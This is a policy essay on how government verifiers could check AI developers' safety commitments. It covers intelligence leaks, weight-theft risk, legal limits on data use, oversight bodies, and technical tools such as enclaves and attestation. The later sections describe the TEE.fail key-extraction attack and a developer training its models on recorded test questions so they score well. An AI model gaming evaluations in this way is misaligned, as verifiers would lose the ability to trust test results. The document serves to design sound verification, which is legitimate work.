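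On 27 June Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, which destroyed data on computers around the world. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) reported that a Pennsylvania hospital group lost access to critical systems for about a week and that three victims alone lost nearly $1 billion. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* reported estimates of the worldwide cost as high as $10 billion.

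The NSA is not responsible for all of this damage. Security researchers found its tool in NotPetya, which also spread in other ways. The National Audit Office found that Britain's health department had received a warning about cyber attacks on hospitals a year before WannaCry. American officials never confirmed that the tool was the NSA's, and they said the government disclosed most of the software flaws it found. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that WannaCry showed the danger of governments stockpiling flaws, according to Fortune (2017).

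The CIA's loss is better documented. In March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of the agency's hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in spring 2016. The range is wide because the network didn't record what its users did. Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, received a 40-year sentence in 2024, partly for this theft and partly for possessing images of child sexual abuse.

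The task force called security in the unit "woefully lax". Staff shared administrator passwords, old data stayed available indefinitely, and there were no effective controls on removable media. Most of the sensitive tools were not compartmented, so staff could access tools they didn't need for their work. Yet the network had met every CIA security requirement in force at the time. A developer that asked an agency only whether its systems complied with the rules could have received an answer that was true but misleading.

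The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder containing the final versions of the CIA's tools. The folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to export. This is modest evidence that compartmentation and size can limit a theft even on a badly run network.

In *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*, Schneier quotes a Washington Post report that the theft led the CIA to shut down some operations and alerted foreign adversaries to the agency's techniques. Senator Ron Wyden published parts of the task force's findings in 2020 and argued that the lax practices were not limited to one part of the intelligence community.

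### Foreign hackers and a verification body

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, disclosed that hackers had stolen records of background investigations covering 21.5 million people, along with 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. The office is not an intelligence agency, but it held the background checks of millions of people with security clearances. American officials suspected China, which denied responsibility.

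Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee reported in 2016 that the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had spotted an intruder in March 2014 and decided to watch him. In May, while OPM was preparing to remove him, a second intruder entered with a contractor's login details. OPM didn't find the second intruder until April 2015. The investigators thought that requiring a second proof of identity at login, which OPM had been slow to introduce, could have prevented or limited the theft.

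The background files listed relatives, debts, foreign contacts and medical treatment. A foreign intelligence service could use them to choose people to bribe or threaten, although there is little public evidence of how the thieves used the files. A verifier that collected files on the engineers who guard model weights would hold similar information.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is more like a verifier of AI commitments, because it checks whether countries comply with a treaty. In April 2018 it was examining the nerve agent used to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer living in England. Four Russian military intelligence officers parked beside its headquarters in The Hague in a car full of equipment for breaking into its wireless network.

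Dutch military intelligence, with British help, caught the four men during the attempt and expelled them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Russian officers from another unit also sent deceptive emails that month to people investigating the poisoning. A civilian body that verified AI developers' safety commitments could expect similar attacks and might need an intelligence agency's protection, even if no agency took part in its inspections.

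### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Recent cases suggest that agencies have become faster at catching some insiders. In October 2024 the CIA analyst Asif Rahman printed two top-secret documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran, and they appeared on social media the next day. The FBI arrested him less than four weeks later, and in June 2025 a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison. However, he had been taking documents home since the spring of 2024.

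In May 2025 the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist in the division of the Defense Intelligence Agency that looks for insider threats. Prosecutors alleged that he had offered secrets to a friendly foreign government and had copied them by hand onto a notepad. The FBI began investigating after a tip about his offer. Controls on printers and removable storage would not prevent copying by hand.

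The case most relevant to AI models is that of Peter Williams, who ran a division of the American defence company L3Harris that made hacking tools for the US government and its allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight components of these tools over about three years and selling them to a Russian broker. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to just over seven years in prison. An agency that relied on a contractor to store or test a developer's weights would have to trust people in similar positions.

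The table compares the main losses and the attempt against the OPCW.

| Case | Route | Volume | Time before discovery | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden | Contractor | More than 1.5 million documents, according to Congress | About 11 months | Second-person approval for transfers |
| Martin | Contractor | About 50 terabytes seized, not all shown to be classified | Nearly 20 years | Effective checks on what staff took home |
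| Shadow Brokers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OPM | Outside intrusion with a contractor's login | Background records of 21.5 million people | About 11 months | Second proof of identity |
| Vault 7 | Employee | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | About a year | Activity monitoring and compartmentation |
| OPCW | Attempted outside intrusion | None known | During the attempt | None identified |
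| Teixeira | Guard member | Hundreds of documents | More than a year | Monitoring of printing; reporting by colleagues |
| Williams | Contractor's manager | At least eight tool components | About three years | Not public |

The discovery times probably make the agencies look better at detecting losses than they are. Several of these losses became known when newspapers published Snowden's documents, WikiLeaks and the Shadow Brokers published what they had obtained, and Teixeira's files spread from Discord to other websites. A foreign intelligence service would normally keep stolen material secret. The CIA task force conceded that if a hostile state had taken the Vault 7 data, "we might still be unaware of the loss". In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group, which other researchers link to China, had used versions of some NSA tools months before the Shadow Brokers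 appeared.

These cases also can't show how often agencies lose secrets, because investigators study failures, and agencies rarely publicise the thefts they prevent or the databases that were never stolen.

### Why weights resemble stolen hacking tools

Much of what Snowden took was information about what agencies were doing, some of which would have gone out of date anyway, but a hacking tool is useful in itself. Brad Smith compared the loss of the NSA's tools to the theft of Tomahawk missiles, but the theft of a program is worse in some ways. The military would notice missing missiles, and a thief could fire each one only once. Copying a program leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed, and the thief can use the copy repeatedly, sell it or combine it with other software. Fortune reported in May 2017 that criminals had already repurposed other tools from the NSA collection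 and were selling them on underground forums.

Model weights have the same properties. A complete copy works as well as the original, and the thief does not need to understand how the developer trained it. The thief can remove its safeguards and make more copies, which the developer cannot recall, just as it cannot recall open weights.

A stolen model may be harder to deal with than a stolen hacking tool. Microsoft could fix the Windows flaw that the NSA's tool exploited, which protected customers who installed the patch, but nobody can release a patch that makes a stolen model less capable. Defenders would have to protect themselves against everything the model could do, including attacks that nobody had tried yet. However, a stolen model loses some of its value as better ones appear, and the thief needs suitable chips to run it.

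A model's size offers limited protection against theft. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, would occupy about a terabyte. The CIA task force thought the Vault 7 thief might have taken as much as 34 terabytes, although it also thought several terabytes were awkward to steal.

Dangerous-capability results take up far less space. Someone could write on a notepad, in one sentence, which kind of attack a model performs best and under what conditions. No agency can make a reader forget that sentence, which would stay valuable until the weakness it described was fixed.

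### Whether a government copy adds risk

Developers also lose secrets. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres. He had begun copying the files in 2022. The New York Times reported that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and stole details of its technology. CSET has warned that foreign states may be able to steal the leading models directly from the companies that built them. The weights are therefore at risk even if no agency has access to them, and the important question is how much an extra copy adds to that risk.

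As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a developer and an agency each have a 3% chance per year of losing the weights, and that their risks are independent. The chance that at least one loses them in a given year is 1 − 0.97 × 0.97, or 5.9%, nearly twice the risk with the developer alone. Over ten years, the chance of a loss is about 26% with one holder and about 46% with two.

The table varies the assumptions.

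| Arrangement | Developer's yearly risk | Yearly risk from the agency's copy | Chance that at least one loses the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer holds the weights | 3% | None | 3% |
| The agency keeps a copy all year | 3% | 3% | 5.9% |
| The agency keeps a copy for 30 days and deletes it | 3% | 0.25% | 3.2% |
| The agency keeps a copy and helps the developer | 1% | 3% | 4.0% |
| The agency guards its copy better and helps the developer a little | 2% | 1% | 3.0% |
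| The agency helps the developer but keeps no copy | 1% | None | 1% |

In practice, the risks of theft from the developer and the agency are unlikely to be independent. If an attacker would succeed against both or neither, the second copy of the weights adds little risk. But an agency's involvement could also make the developer less secure. If the agency held the developer's security designs as well as its weights, someone who obtained the designs from the agency could use them to break into the developer. And if the agency held weights from five companies, a single leak like Vault 7 could expose all five companies' weights.

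The best reply to these worries is that agencies might improve developers' security by more than their own copies of the weights weaken it. Agencies know which foreign services are trying to steal the weights and how. CSET points out that they also have long experience running facilities at different security levels, and can share good practice even when the underlying intelligence is too sensitive to pass on. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers more access to the government's staff vetting and to its penetration testing, in which friendly hackers look for weaknesses.

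This could make a large difference to a badly protected developer. Suppose the developer's yearly risk was 10% and the agency's was 3%. The agency's help would offset the risk from the extra copy if it cut the developer's risk to about 7.2%. But if both started at 3%, no amount of help could offset it, because the agency's copy alone would carry a 3% risk. The reply works only if the agency guards the weights better than the developer does. Vault 7 shows that an agency's security isn't always better, even for its most sensitive systems, and there is no public comparison of agencies' and developers' current security.

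Mitch and colleagues expect voluntary collaboration to improve security only in some areas and only at the companies that choose to take part. They expect compulsory standards, backed by inspections and government penetration tests, to give the strongest protection. CSET warns that protecting heavily used models against state-level attackers could take years.

An agency can do most security work for a developer without a copy of the model's weights. It can warn the developer about a foreign hacking campaign, vet an engineer or test defenses by trying to break into a server room. The value of this work is therefore a weak argument for giving the agency a copy, particularly if it can test the model on the developer's own systems.

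If an agency does need a copy, the added risk depends heavily on how long it keeps the copy. In the illustration, deleting it after 30 days removes more than 90% of that risk. This works only if the agency deletes every copy, including backups and any held by contractors, and someone outside the agency can confirm the deletion.

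## Legal limits on use, and the bodies that enforce them

Besides setting a deletion date for verification data, a government could restrict what an agency collects, what it does with the data and who else may see them. Each of these limits already exists somewhere in the law, mostly for data unrelated to AI, and the exceptions often matter more than the rules.

### Limits on collection, use and retention

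Purpose limitation would let an agency use a developer's records only to check the commitment named in its request. Wording the purpose as "checking the cyber-testing promise" would rule out most other uses, but a purpose as broad as "protecting national security" would allow almost any use.

A later government can also change or ignore the rule. Answers to the 1940 census were confidential by law, but Congress suspended that protection in 1942, and the following year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, D.C. In November 2025, a federal judge ruled that the tax authorities had broken the law by giving immigration officers about 47,000 taxpayers' addresses. A deletion date is safer in this respect, because a later government cannot use data that no longer exist.

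Minimisation under FISA mostly happens after agencies have collected a target's messages, when they limit what they keep and share about Americans. A verifier can minimise earlier, by requesting less data. If a model's safeguards fail in one of every 1,000 conversations, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one failure, so the verifier would have little reason to ask for millions. If the safeguards failed in only one of every million conversations, a 95% chance of catching one would require a sample of about three million. It would then make more sense for the developer to search its own records under the verifier's supervision and show only the results.

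Deletion deadlines tend to have many exceptions. A 2014 law generally bars intelligence agencies from keeping private communications for more than five years if no participant consented to their collection. Agencies can keep a message longer if it contains foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, if it is encrypted, if everyone involved is foreign, or if the head of the agency decides that national security requires it. The law might not protect chatbot conversations that a developer hands over voluntarily, because the agency could argue that the developer was a participant and consented.

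Bans on passing data to others also vary in how easy they are to enforce. A ban on giving a developer's records to its competitors is fairly simple to enforce, although some contractors work for both agencies and AI companies. A ban on using the data in procurement is harder, since an official who has read about a developer's failed test can't forget it when choosing which model to buy. Keeping verifiers out of purchasing decisions for a year or two is probably the practical solution. A ban on using the data for foreign intelligence would be the hardest to enforce inside an agency like the NSA, because a breach might leave no trace outside the agency.

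A complete ban on using the data in prosecutions would go too far, because it would protect a developer that lied about its tests. A narrower rule, like the one in aviation, could protect engineers who report mistakes. American pilots can report their errors to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator does not use the reports to punish them unless the reports concern a crime or an accident. Pilots seem to trust this rule, since NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976.

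### American confidentiality laws

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and other confidential business information that they learn through their work, unless another law authorises the disclosure. The act would cover a developer's training methods, but it restricts only disclosure, so an NSA team could apply those methods to the agency's own models without violating the act. Prosecutions are rare. The Supreme Court ruled in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the act, although they can ask a court to review a decision to disclose.

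A written promise of confidentiality gives a company more protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company may be entitled to compensation if the government guarantees the secrecy of its data and then discloses the data or uses them for another purpose. The confidentiality terms under Executive Order 14409 could therefore be worth a lot of money to a developer. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers to examine those terms before taking part.

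The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects security information that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security about systems such as power grids and banks. The government may not release this "protected critical infrastructure information" under freedom-of-information laws, and nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit if the company submitted it in good faith. Criminal investigators and Congress can still receive it, and agencies may still get the same facts in other ways. A developer's security designs might qualify if its data centres count as critical infrastructure. In 2006 Congress's auditors found that the department struggled to persuade companies to take part, partly because it could not say clearly how it would use the information or who would see it.

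The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the technical signs of an attack, and measures to defend against attacks. According to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), a company that shares them with the government keeps its legal privileges and the confidentiality of its commercial information, and gets an exemption from antitrust law. Regulators may not use the indicators to punish the company's lawful activities, but agencies can use them to investigate certain crimes, including espionage and identity theft.

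According to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025), the Department of Homeland Security shared 12 million unclassified indicators and defensive measures with private organisations under the act in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017. The increase is evidence that the channel is used, but not that agencies kept every secret. The act would not cover most verification data, because a record of a safety test is not a threat indicator. Ropes & Gray warns that even companies in the government's vulnerability clearinghouse should check that what they share qualifies for protection, since someone could later subpoena it.

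Congress has also let the act lapse twice, in late 2025 and again early in 2026. It renewed the protections retroactively on 3 February, but a developer that shared a flaw during a lapse would have had no assurance of being covered. The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, and the House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the act through 2035. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reported that the two chambers were still negotiating the bill on 18 November. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, has held up a long renewal over free-speech concerns. Industry groups quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) said that the clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle,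 depends on the act's protections.

The strictest of these laws protects official statistics. Under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002, an agency that promises confidentiality and collects data only for statistics may not use identifiable data for anything else, including regulation and law enforcement, without consent. Congress can still get data to oversee the statistical work, and Homeland Security may scan the agencies' networks for intruders. The act suits verification poorly because a verifier has to reach a conclusion about a particular company, but it could protect a survey of how often safeguards fail across the industry.

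The second column of the table is an inference from the wording of each law.

| Law | Would it protect users' conversations? | Penalty for staff who break it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act | Only where they contain business secrets | Up to a year in prison, and dismissal |
| Critical infrastructure act | Probably not | Up to a year in prison, and dismissal |
| Cyber-threat sharing act | Only the parts that describe a threat | Sanctions that the government's own procedures set |
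| Statistics act | Yes, if an agency collected them only for statistics | Up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine |

### Confidentiality at the international inspectorates

The IAEA's agreements with governments require it to keep commercial secrets and other confidential information to itself. A government can ask inspectors to study especially sensitive designs on the government's premises, so that the IAEA never holds a copy. The IAEA may pass specific findings to staff who need them and, as the main exception to confidentiality, to its board, which represents 35 governments. Its restricted reports on Iran have regularly reached journalists within hours of going to members.

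The OPCW sorts confidential information into three levels. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and a commission settles disputes between the organisation and its member states about breaches. The treaty exempts the organisation from liability for leaks by its staff. Staff of either body are generally immune from prosecution for their official work unless the head of that body waives the immunity, so dismissal is often the heaviest penalty in practice.

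In 2019 leaked documents cast doubt on the OPCW's finding that a toxic chemical had probably been used as a weapon in the Syrian city of Douma. An OPCW investigation concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors, whose supporters considered them whistleblowers, had breached confidentiality. Strict secrecy rules can protect a company's data, but they can also discourage inspectors from reporting their employer's mistakes.

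### Courts, inspectors general and Congress

A court can order an agency to stop, but usually only if someone with a legal right to sue brings a case, and Executive Order 14409 gives developers no such right. Developers may be able to rely on agencies' own written rules. In July 2026 a federal appeals court held that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had to follow their regulation on dismissals before firing staff who had worked on diversity programmes, according to Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents*. The agencies' past failure to follow the regulation did not excuse them from doing so. A deletion date in a formal regulation or contract would therefore protect a developer better than a general assurance.

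Users would find it harder to sue, because they would seldom learn that an agency had read their conversations, and because the government can ask a court to dismiss a case on the ground that it would expose state secrets. TechFreedom's *SCOTUS Should Curb Use of State Secrets Privilege in Surveillance Lawsuits*, which presents a think tank's brief to the Supreme Court, argues that such dismissals prevent judges from reviewing FISA surveillance.

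Inspectors general work inside agencies but also report to Congress. They can read classified files and publish findings, but they can only recommend changes. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's, whose office had checked the NSA's security fixes after Edward Snowden's leaks. A federal judge ruled in September that he had broken the law by failing to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. She did not reinstate them, because he could give notice and dismiss them again. The offices still function, and in 2025 the Justice Department's office published its review of FBI searches.

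Congress's intelligence committees can issue subpoenas, read classified reports and cut an agency's budget, but their members cannot freely discuss what they learn. In July 2003, after a briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate the programme because he was unable to consult his staff or outside experts, but the surveillance continued.

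The committees may become more active after Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that Democrats will use hearings and subpoenas to examine CAISSI's independence, the Pentagon's dealings with frontier developers and how companies test their models. This kind of oversight is strongest when the president's opponents control Congress, so developers cannot count on it from one election to the next.

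### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can read classified records, which helped it find the bulk telephone programme unlawful, but it cannot order an agency to do anything. It needs three of its five members for a quorum. In early 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving only one member, the Republican Beth Williams.

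Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 they won before Judge Reggie Walton, who had criticised the NSA's handling of telephone records in 2009. On 1 July the D.C. Circuit appeals court put his ruling on hold in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The judges reasoned that the board's statute does not explicitly limit the president's power to remove members, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Firing of Federal Privacy Board Democrats Reinstated* reported.

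The appeal then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a similar case about the FTC. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three that Congress cannot bar the president from dismissing FTC commissioners without cause, and overruled a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates comes with executive power, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) noted, but his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve.

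The privacy board only investigates and advises, so its members might have a better case against being fired than the FTC's members. In November their lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that Congress had shown it wanted an independent board by moving it out of the president's executive office and deleting a clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). Under the FTC ruling, the president could probably also dismiss the members of a proposed AI commission at will if the commission could fine companies.

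The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) lacks a quorum, but its staff have continued to publish reports under their own names. One in April 2026 praised Section 702 and warned that FBI staff might miss threats if they searched for Americans too rarely. Civil-liberties lawyers rejected it as the work of a single member, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A later staff report concluded that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and clarity, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press* page. The board cannot release its own report on facial recognition at airports without a quorum, as Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* explains.

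The board also helps to oversee safeguards for Europeans' data under a US-EU agreement, so its ability to function affects many foreign users of American chatbots. Even with all its seats filled, the board might have no authority over the verification of AI developers, because Congress limited its work to counterterrorism.

### Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner has firmer protection from dismissal. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the commissioner must be a current or former senior judge. The prime minister needs the approval of both houses of Parliament to remove a commissioner, except in cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence. The commissioner and a group of other judges approve most surveillance warrants before they take effect, and the commissioner's inspectors visit the agencies.

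The commissioner must tell people about a serious error that affected them if disclosure is in the public interest. Under the act, a breach of someone's human rights does not by itself make an error serious. The commissioner reports every year to the prime minister, who publishes the report but may remove sensitive passages.

An independent overseer can still lack the information it needs. MI5 kept its storage failures from the commissioner for about three years, and inspectors had no easy way to find them. The commissioner mainly oversees the use of surveillance powers, so test logs that a developer gave GCHQ voluntarily might fall outside that role. But the prime minister can direct the commissioner to review other parts of the agencies' work, so Britain could probably bring those logs under oversight without a new law.

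### Secret rules and public confidence

Many critics argue that secret bodies applying secret rules can't earn public confidence. Chin's *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* explains that the American surveillance court ordinarily hears only the government's side. Americans for Prosperity's *Unlikely allies ask U.S. Supreme Court to hear case on “secret law”* blames this arrangement for the court's approval of the bulk collection of telephone records. The critics have a good case, because a public court later rejected the secret court's reasoning.

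Cleared advocates, lawyers with security clearances who can argue against the government, are a partial remedy because they can only help if the law requires the court to hear them. According to the Brennan Center, one of them, Amy Jeffress, urged the surveillance court in 2015 to make the FBI justify its searches of Section 702 data. The court refused but told the FBI to report on the searches. The reports revealed improper searches, and in 2018 the court accepted her proposal. In 2016, however, the court appointed no advocate for its yearly review of Section 702, even though it learned during that review that the NSA had broken its rules for years.

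Unclassified summaries would let the public judge the process without seeing the test items. The Huawei centre's oversight board published unflattering reports every year while the centre's staff did sensitive work. For AI verification, a summary could give the number of requests, the kinds of data collected and any breaches. The duty to publish needs some penalty for non-compliance, since the government has already missed the legal deadline for releasing the surveillance court's March 2026 ruling.

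Notifying the developer is useful because the developer knows its own systems and can spot an excessive request. Companies that receive Section 702 orders can already challenge them, and the court has 30 days to rule, according to WBAA. But a developer that hopes to sell its model to the NSA may not object strongly on its users' behalf, so users would need their own advocate.

Agency staff may be the only people who know about a breach. Under a 1998 law, they can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to Congress. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine because Justice Department lawyers said it fell outside the law. Congress learned of the complaint only because the inspector general disclosed its existence,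 and Trump dismissed the inspector general the following year. A protected channel for verification staff should therefore let them report directly to Congress or a judge.

These measures would give the public reasons to trust the process even without seeing the evidence. But they do not help much if the president can leave an oversight body without enough members to act, as happened to the privacy board.

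### Specimen rules for user conversations

User conversations need the tightest rules because the people in them never agreed to the checks. The following example assumes that Congress has enacted the rules and that an agency wants to know whether a developer's restrictions on help with hacking are effective in practice. The numbers are illustrative.

1. The agency names one commitment, explains why test records and interviews would not settle the question, and asks for at most 3,000 conversations from a stated month. It may not get around the limit by buying similar data from a broker.
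2. The developer and a cleared advocate for users receive the request and have ten working days to object. A judge decides within 30 days.
3. The developer draws a random sample by a method that the agency chooses, and removes names and account details. Foreign users get the same protection as Americans. The warrant requirement that campaigners want for Section 702 would not help foreign users, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out.
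4. Named staff read the conversations on the developer's premises. The system records every search, filter and AI-generated summary, and an outside auditor can read the log.
5. The agency uses the conversations only to judge the commitment. It may not use them for foreign intelligence, procurement or training its own models, or share them with another company. If the developer lied about its safeguards, the agency may give the evidence to a regulator or prosecutor.
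6. If a conversation reveals an imminent threat to someone's life, staff may tell the police and must inform the judge within a day. They may not report users' other crimes.
7. Anyone who deliberately misuses a conversation faces up to five years in prison, as under the statistics act. The agency must tell the affected users, who can sue for a fixed sum, and it may make no new requests until the auditor confirms that it has fixed the problem.
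8. The developer and the agency delete every copy of the sample and every extract from it within 60 days. If the developer disputes the findings, the judge keeps the relevant conversations under seal until the dispute ends. The auditor checks backups and contractors' systems, and publishes the result.

The sixth rule will probably be the most disputed, because staff might read a confession to a serious past crime and have to stay silent. But if staff could report every crime they found, each safety check would become a search of thousands of people who weren't suspected of anything.

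## Technical ways to check a developer without copying its secrets

Deletion dates and limits on use only matter once an agency holds a developer's data. A verifier that never receives the data can't leak it or search it for something else. Arms inspectors and computer scientists have looked for ways to answer a question about a secret object without its owner handing it over, and some of their methods now work on AI models, though mostly small ones.

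### Managed access and information barriers

Managed access is inspection in which the host may hide sensitive items if it shows compliance in some other way. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has detailed rules for it. A country that suspects another of cheating can request a short-notice inspection. The host may cover equipment, put away papers and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to whether a listed chemical is present, or open only some buildings, which the inspectors pick at random. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts by other means. No country requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so countries have used the rules only in exercises.

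An AI developer could use the same approach for its cyber tests. It might show an inspector the dates, model names and scores in its records but cover the test questions. If it also covered the model names, it would need another way to show which model it had tested. The developer has to trust the inspector with whatever it leaves uncovered, and this approach doesn't prove to the inspector that the records are genuine.

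An information barrier lets an inspector see the result of a test without seeing the measurements. The radiation from a nuclear warhead reveals details of its design, so no owner wants a foreign inspector to record it. With a barrier, a detector measures the warhead inside a sealed system, a simple computer compares the readings with agreed thresholds, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated such a system to Russian colleagues at Los Alamos on a classified weapon component. The system checked, among other things, whether the object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount.

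The host may fear that the box secretly stores the readings, and the inspector may fear that the host has rigged the light. Britain and Norway, which began to develop a barrier together in 2007, used simple parts and made identical copies. The inspectors choose one copy for the measurement and take another apart, so a host that rigs a copy can't know whether that copy will be used or taken apart.

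A green light also proves only that an object meets the thresholds, so a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium could pass as a warhead. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed comparing each warhead with one that both sides accept as genuine. The host secretly preloads neutron detectors with the inverse of the pattern that a genuine warhead would produce. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to the same count, which reveals nothing about the design, while a fake leaves a visible pattern. Researchers tested the idea in 2016, using metal cubes instead of warheads. No treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to identify warheads.

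### Testing on the developer's premises

The simplest way to keep model weights from leaving a developer is to test them on its premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers show the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. An AI tool could summarise anything too sensitive for even those auditors to read.

If a tester examines a model on the developer's machine, the weights stay in the building, but she has to trust that the developer has connected her to the right model. The developer can also record her questions and train its next model to do well on them. Sending the model to the tester keeps the questions secret but gives her the model. NIST opened a programme of this kind in July 2026, in which developers submit models for testing on data the developers can't see, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI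 Technology Evaluation Program*.

Baker and colleagues propose a room that neither side fully controls. The verifier supplies and operates the computers inside, while the developer controls the space around it, searches people as they leave and limits how much data can pass through the cables. Much like an information barrier, the room can take in a large amount of secret data but lets out only a short answer. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a larger version, also still a proposal, in which the parties jointly build and guard a neutral data centre.

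### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, does a similar job inside a computer. It is an isolated part of the machine whose contents the hardware encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read them. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a procedure that uses enclaves to keep a model secret from the tester and the test secret from the developer.

The two sides first agree on a program, for example one that runs a set of questions through the model and outputs the number of dangerous answers. If their code has to fit together closely, they can test it with a fake model and fake questions. One side then rents a server with an enclave and loads the program.

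In remote attestation, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software in the enclave and puts it in a report signed with a key that the chip maker vouches for. The other party can check the signature from anywhere and confirm that the fingerprint matches the agreed program. That party also sends a fresh random number that the signed report must include, which stops the host from reusing an old report, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains. The developer uploads its encrypted weights and the tester uploads her encrypted questions only after these checks. The enclave then runs the program and releases the result.

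Both sides have to trust the program, because an enclave will run a program even if it leaks everything. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the output to "pass" or "fail". That answer carries one bit of information, while a large model's weights can take up about a terabyte.

They also have to trust the hardware maker, which is harder. Nvidia's H100 chip doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other chips, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The unencrypted links matter for frontier models, which need many chips at once. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do encrypt these links, and a chip releases its keys only after the attestation succeeds, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

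Someone who can open the server is a bigger threat. *PAL\*M* (2026), which proposes a way to attest to the properties of large models, doesn't cover physical attacks. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, notes that the system isn't designed to stop sophisticated physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using less than $1,000 of equipment, they read the traffic between a processor and its memory and extracted secret keys, including ones that Intel processors use to sign attestations. Someone with such a key could fake a report that an enclave was running the agreed program.

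The UN board doubts that enclaves can keep secrets from every state. This is a problem if the verifier is an intelligence agency such as the NSA, which is one of the organisations most able to break into an enclave. A developer that used an enclave to keep its weights from the NSA would still be relying partly on the law and the agency's restraint.

### Showing that the released model is the one tested

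A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code for a file of any size. Changing a single weight in a model's file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code or to reconstruct a file from its code. A developer can therefore publish the hash of its model's weights without revealing them.

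Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June and wants to show that it tested the same weights for cyber misuse in May.

1. On 10 May the developer computes the hash of the finished weights and gives it to the verifier, who enters it in a public log with the date. The verifier also records the hashes of the test program and the questions.
2. The developer and the verifier load the weights and the test into an enclave. The enclave computes the hash of the weights it has received and stops if it differs from the one in the log.
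3. The enclave runs the test. It then signs a statement that links the hash of the weights, the hashes of the program and questions, and the result.
4. After the release, every server that answers customers runs the model in its own enclave, which computes the hash of the weights it loads. The verifier picks 300 servers at random and asks each for a freshly signed hash. If 1% of the servers were using other weights, she would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.
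5. If every hash matches and the test came before the release, the verifier reports "yes". Otherwise, she reports "no". She keeps the hashes and signed statements but never holds the weights or any customer's conversation.

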